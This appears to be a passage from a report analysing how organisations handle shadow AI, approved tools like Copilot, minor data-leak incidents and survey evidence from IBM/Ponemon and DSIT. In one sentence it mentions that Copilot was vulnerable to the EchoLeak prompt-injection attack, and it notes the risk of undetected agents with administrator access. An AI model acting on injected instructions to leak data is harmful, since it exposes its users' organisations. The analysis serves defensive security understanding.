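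One of the main strategies was to give staff an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Participants thought this reduced but didn't end shadow AI (staff using unapproved AI tools), because people were used to ChatGPT or found that it did more. The employer has a contract with the vendor of an approved tool and can see how staff use it. The tool can still be vulnerable to prompt injection, as Copilot was to the EchoLeak attack. Vendors also turned on new AI features in software that the employer had already approved, sometimes before the security team had assessed them.

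Participants reported no unapproved agents. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that there were none, because the participants were leaders, and some of them said administrators could install software without asking anyone. An agent with an administrator's access would be more dangerous than a chatbot on a clerk's phone and might be just as hard to detect.

The interviews also offer rare evidence of how organisations respond to small AI incidents. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and code containing personal information to public tools. Participants generally considered the harm minor, and several organisations responded with training, which rarely dealt with shadow AI explicitly. One participant said their organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic action. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that each harmless incident makes the next seem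 more normal. This is plausible, but interviews at one point in time can't show attitudes changing.

DeepSeek was the only tool that all 27 organisations had blocked, and they did so after a government warning about it. Their own incidents had not led to such a uniform response. The warning was also easy to follow, because blocking one website takes little effort and staff had plenty of other tools to use.

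### Before and after an AI incident

None of these surveys followed the same organisations from before an AI incident to after it. DSIT and Ponemon both survey a new sample each year, so a rise or fall between editions can't show that any one organisation changed, or that an incident was the reason. The research on AI has no study like the ransomware one, which compared victims with similar firms at two dates.

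Ponemon recontacted the 602 organisations in its 2026 sample once, in May 2026, and 456 answered. IBM reports that 356 of these knew of recent reports about highly advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The follow-up found that 85% planned to increase security spending, which according to Emerging Europe is a share of those 356. IBM contrasts the 85% with the 64% of the original sample that planned to spend more after their breach, and concludes that organisations are starting to act on future risk without waiting for an incident.

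The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 85% who planned to spend more are a share of the 356 organisations that knew about the models. That is about 303 organisations, or 66% of the 456 that answered in May. If none of the other 100 planned to spend more, the overall share was almost the same as before. All 456 had also already had a breach, so the follow-up can't separate the effect of reading about a threat from the effect of a recent breach.

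IBM reports that more than half of organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach, an 88% increase on the year before. These plans don't mean the tools are in place, and IBM's next report could show how many organisations bought them only if Ponemon asked the same organisations again.

It would be hard to tell from a general survey whether AI incidents lead businesses to adopt new controls, because too few respondents would have an incident. If DSIT followed its 2,112 businesses for a year, about 530 would be using or adopting AI. If 5% of those had an AI incident, that would be about 26 businesses. With a group that small, the share adopting a new control would probably have to rise by at least 20 percentage points before the increase could be distinguished from chance.

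IBM's sample is better suited to a follow-up. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and if they responded at the same rate as the others did in May, a follow-up would reach about 96 of them, close to the 102 victims in the ransomware study. Ponemon could ask which controls these organisations now have and compare them with the organisations whose breaches did not involve AI. But it has no detailed record of their controls from before the breach, so the organisations would have to describe those controls from memory.
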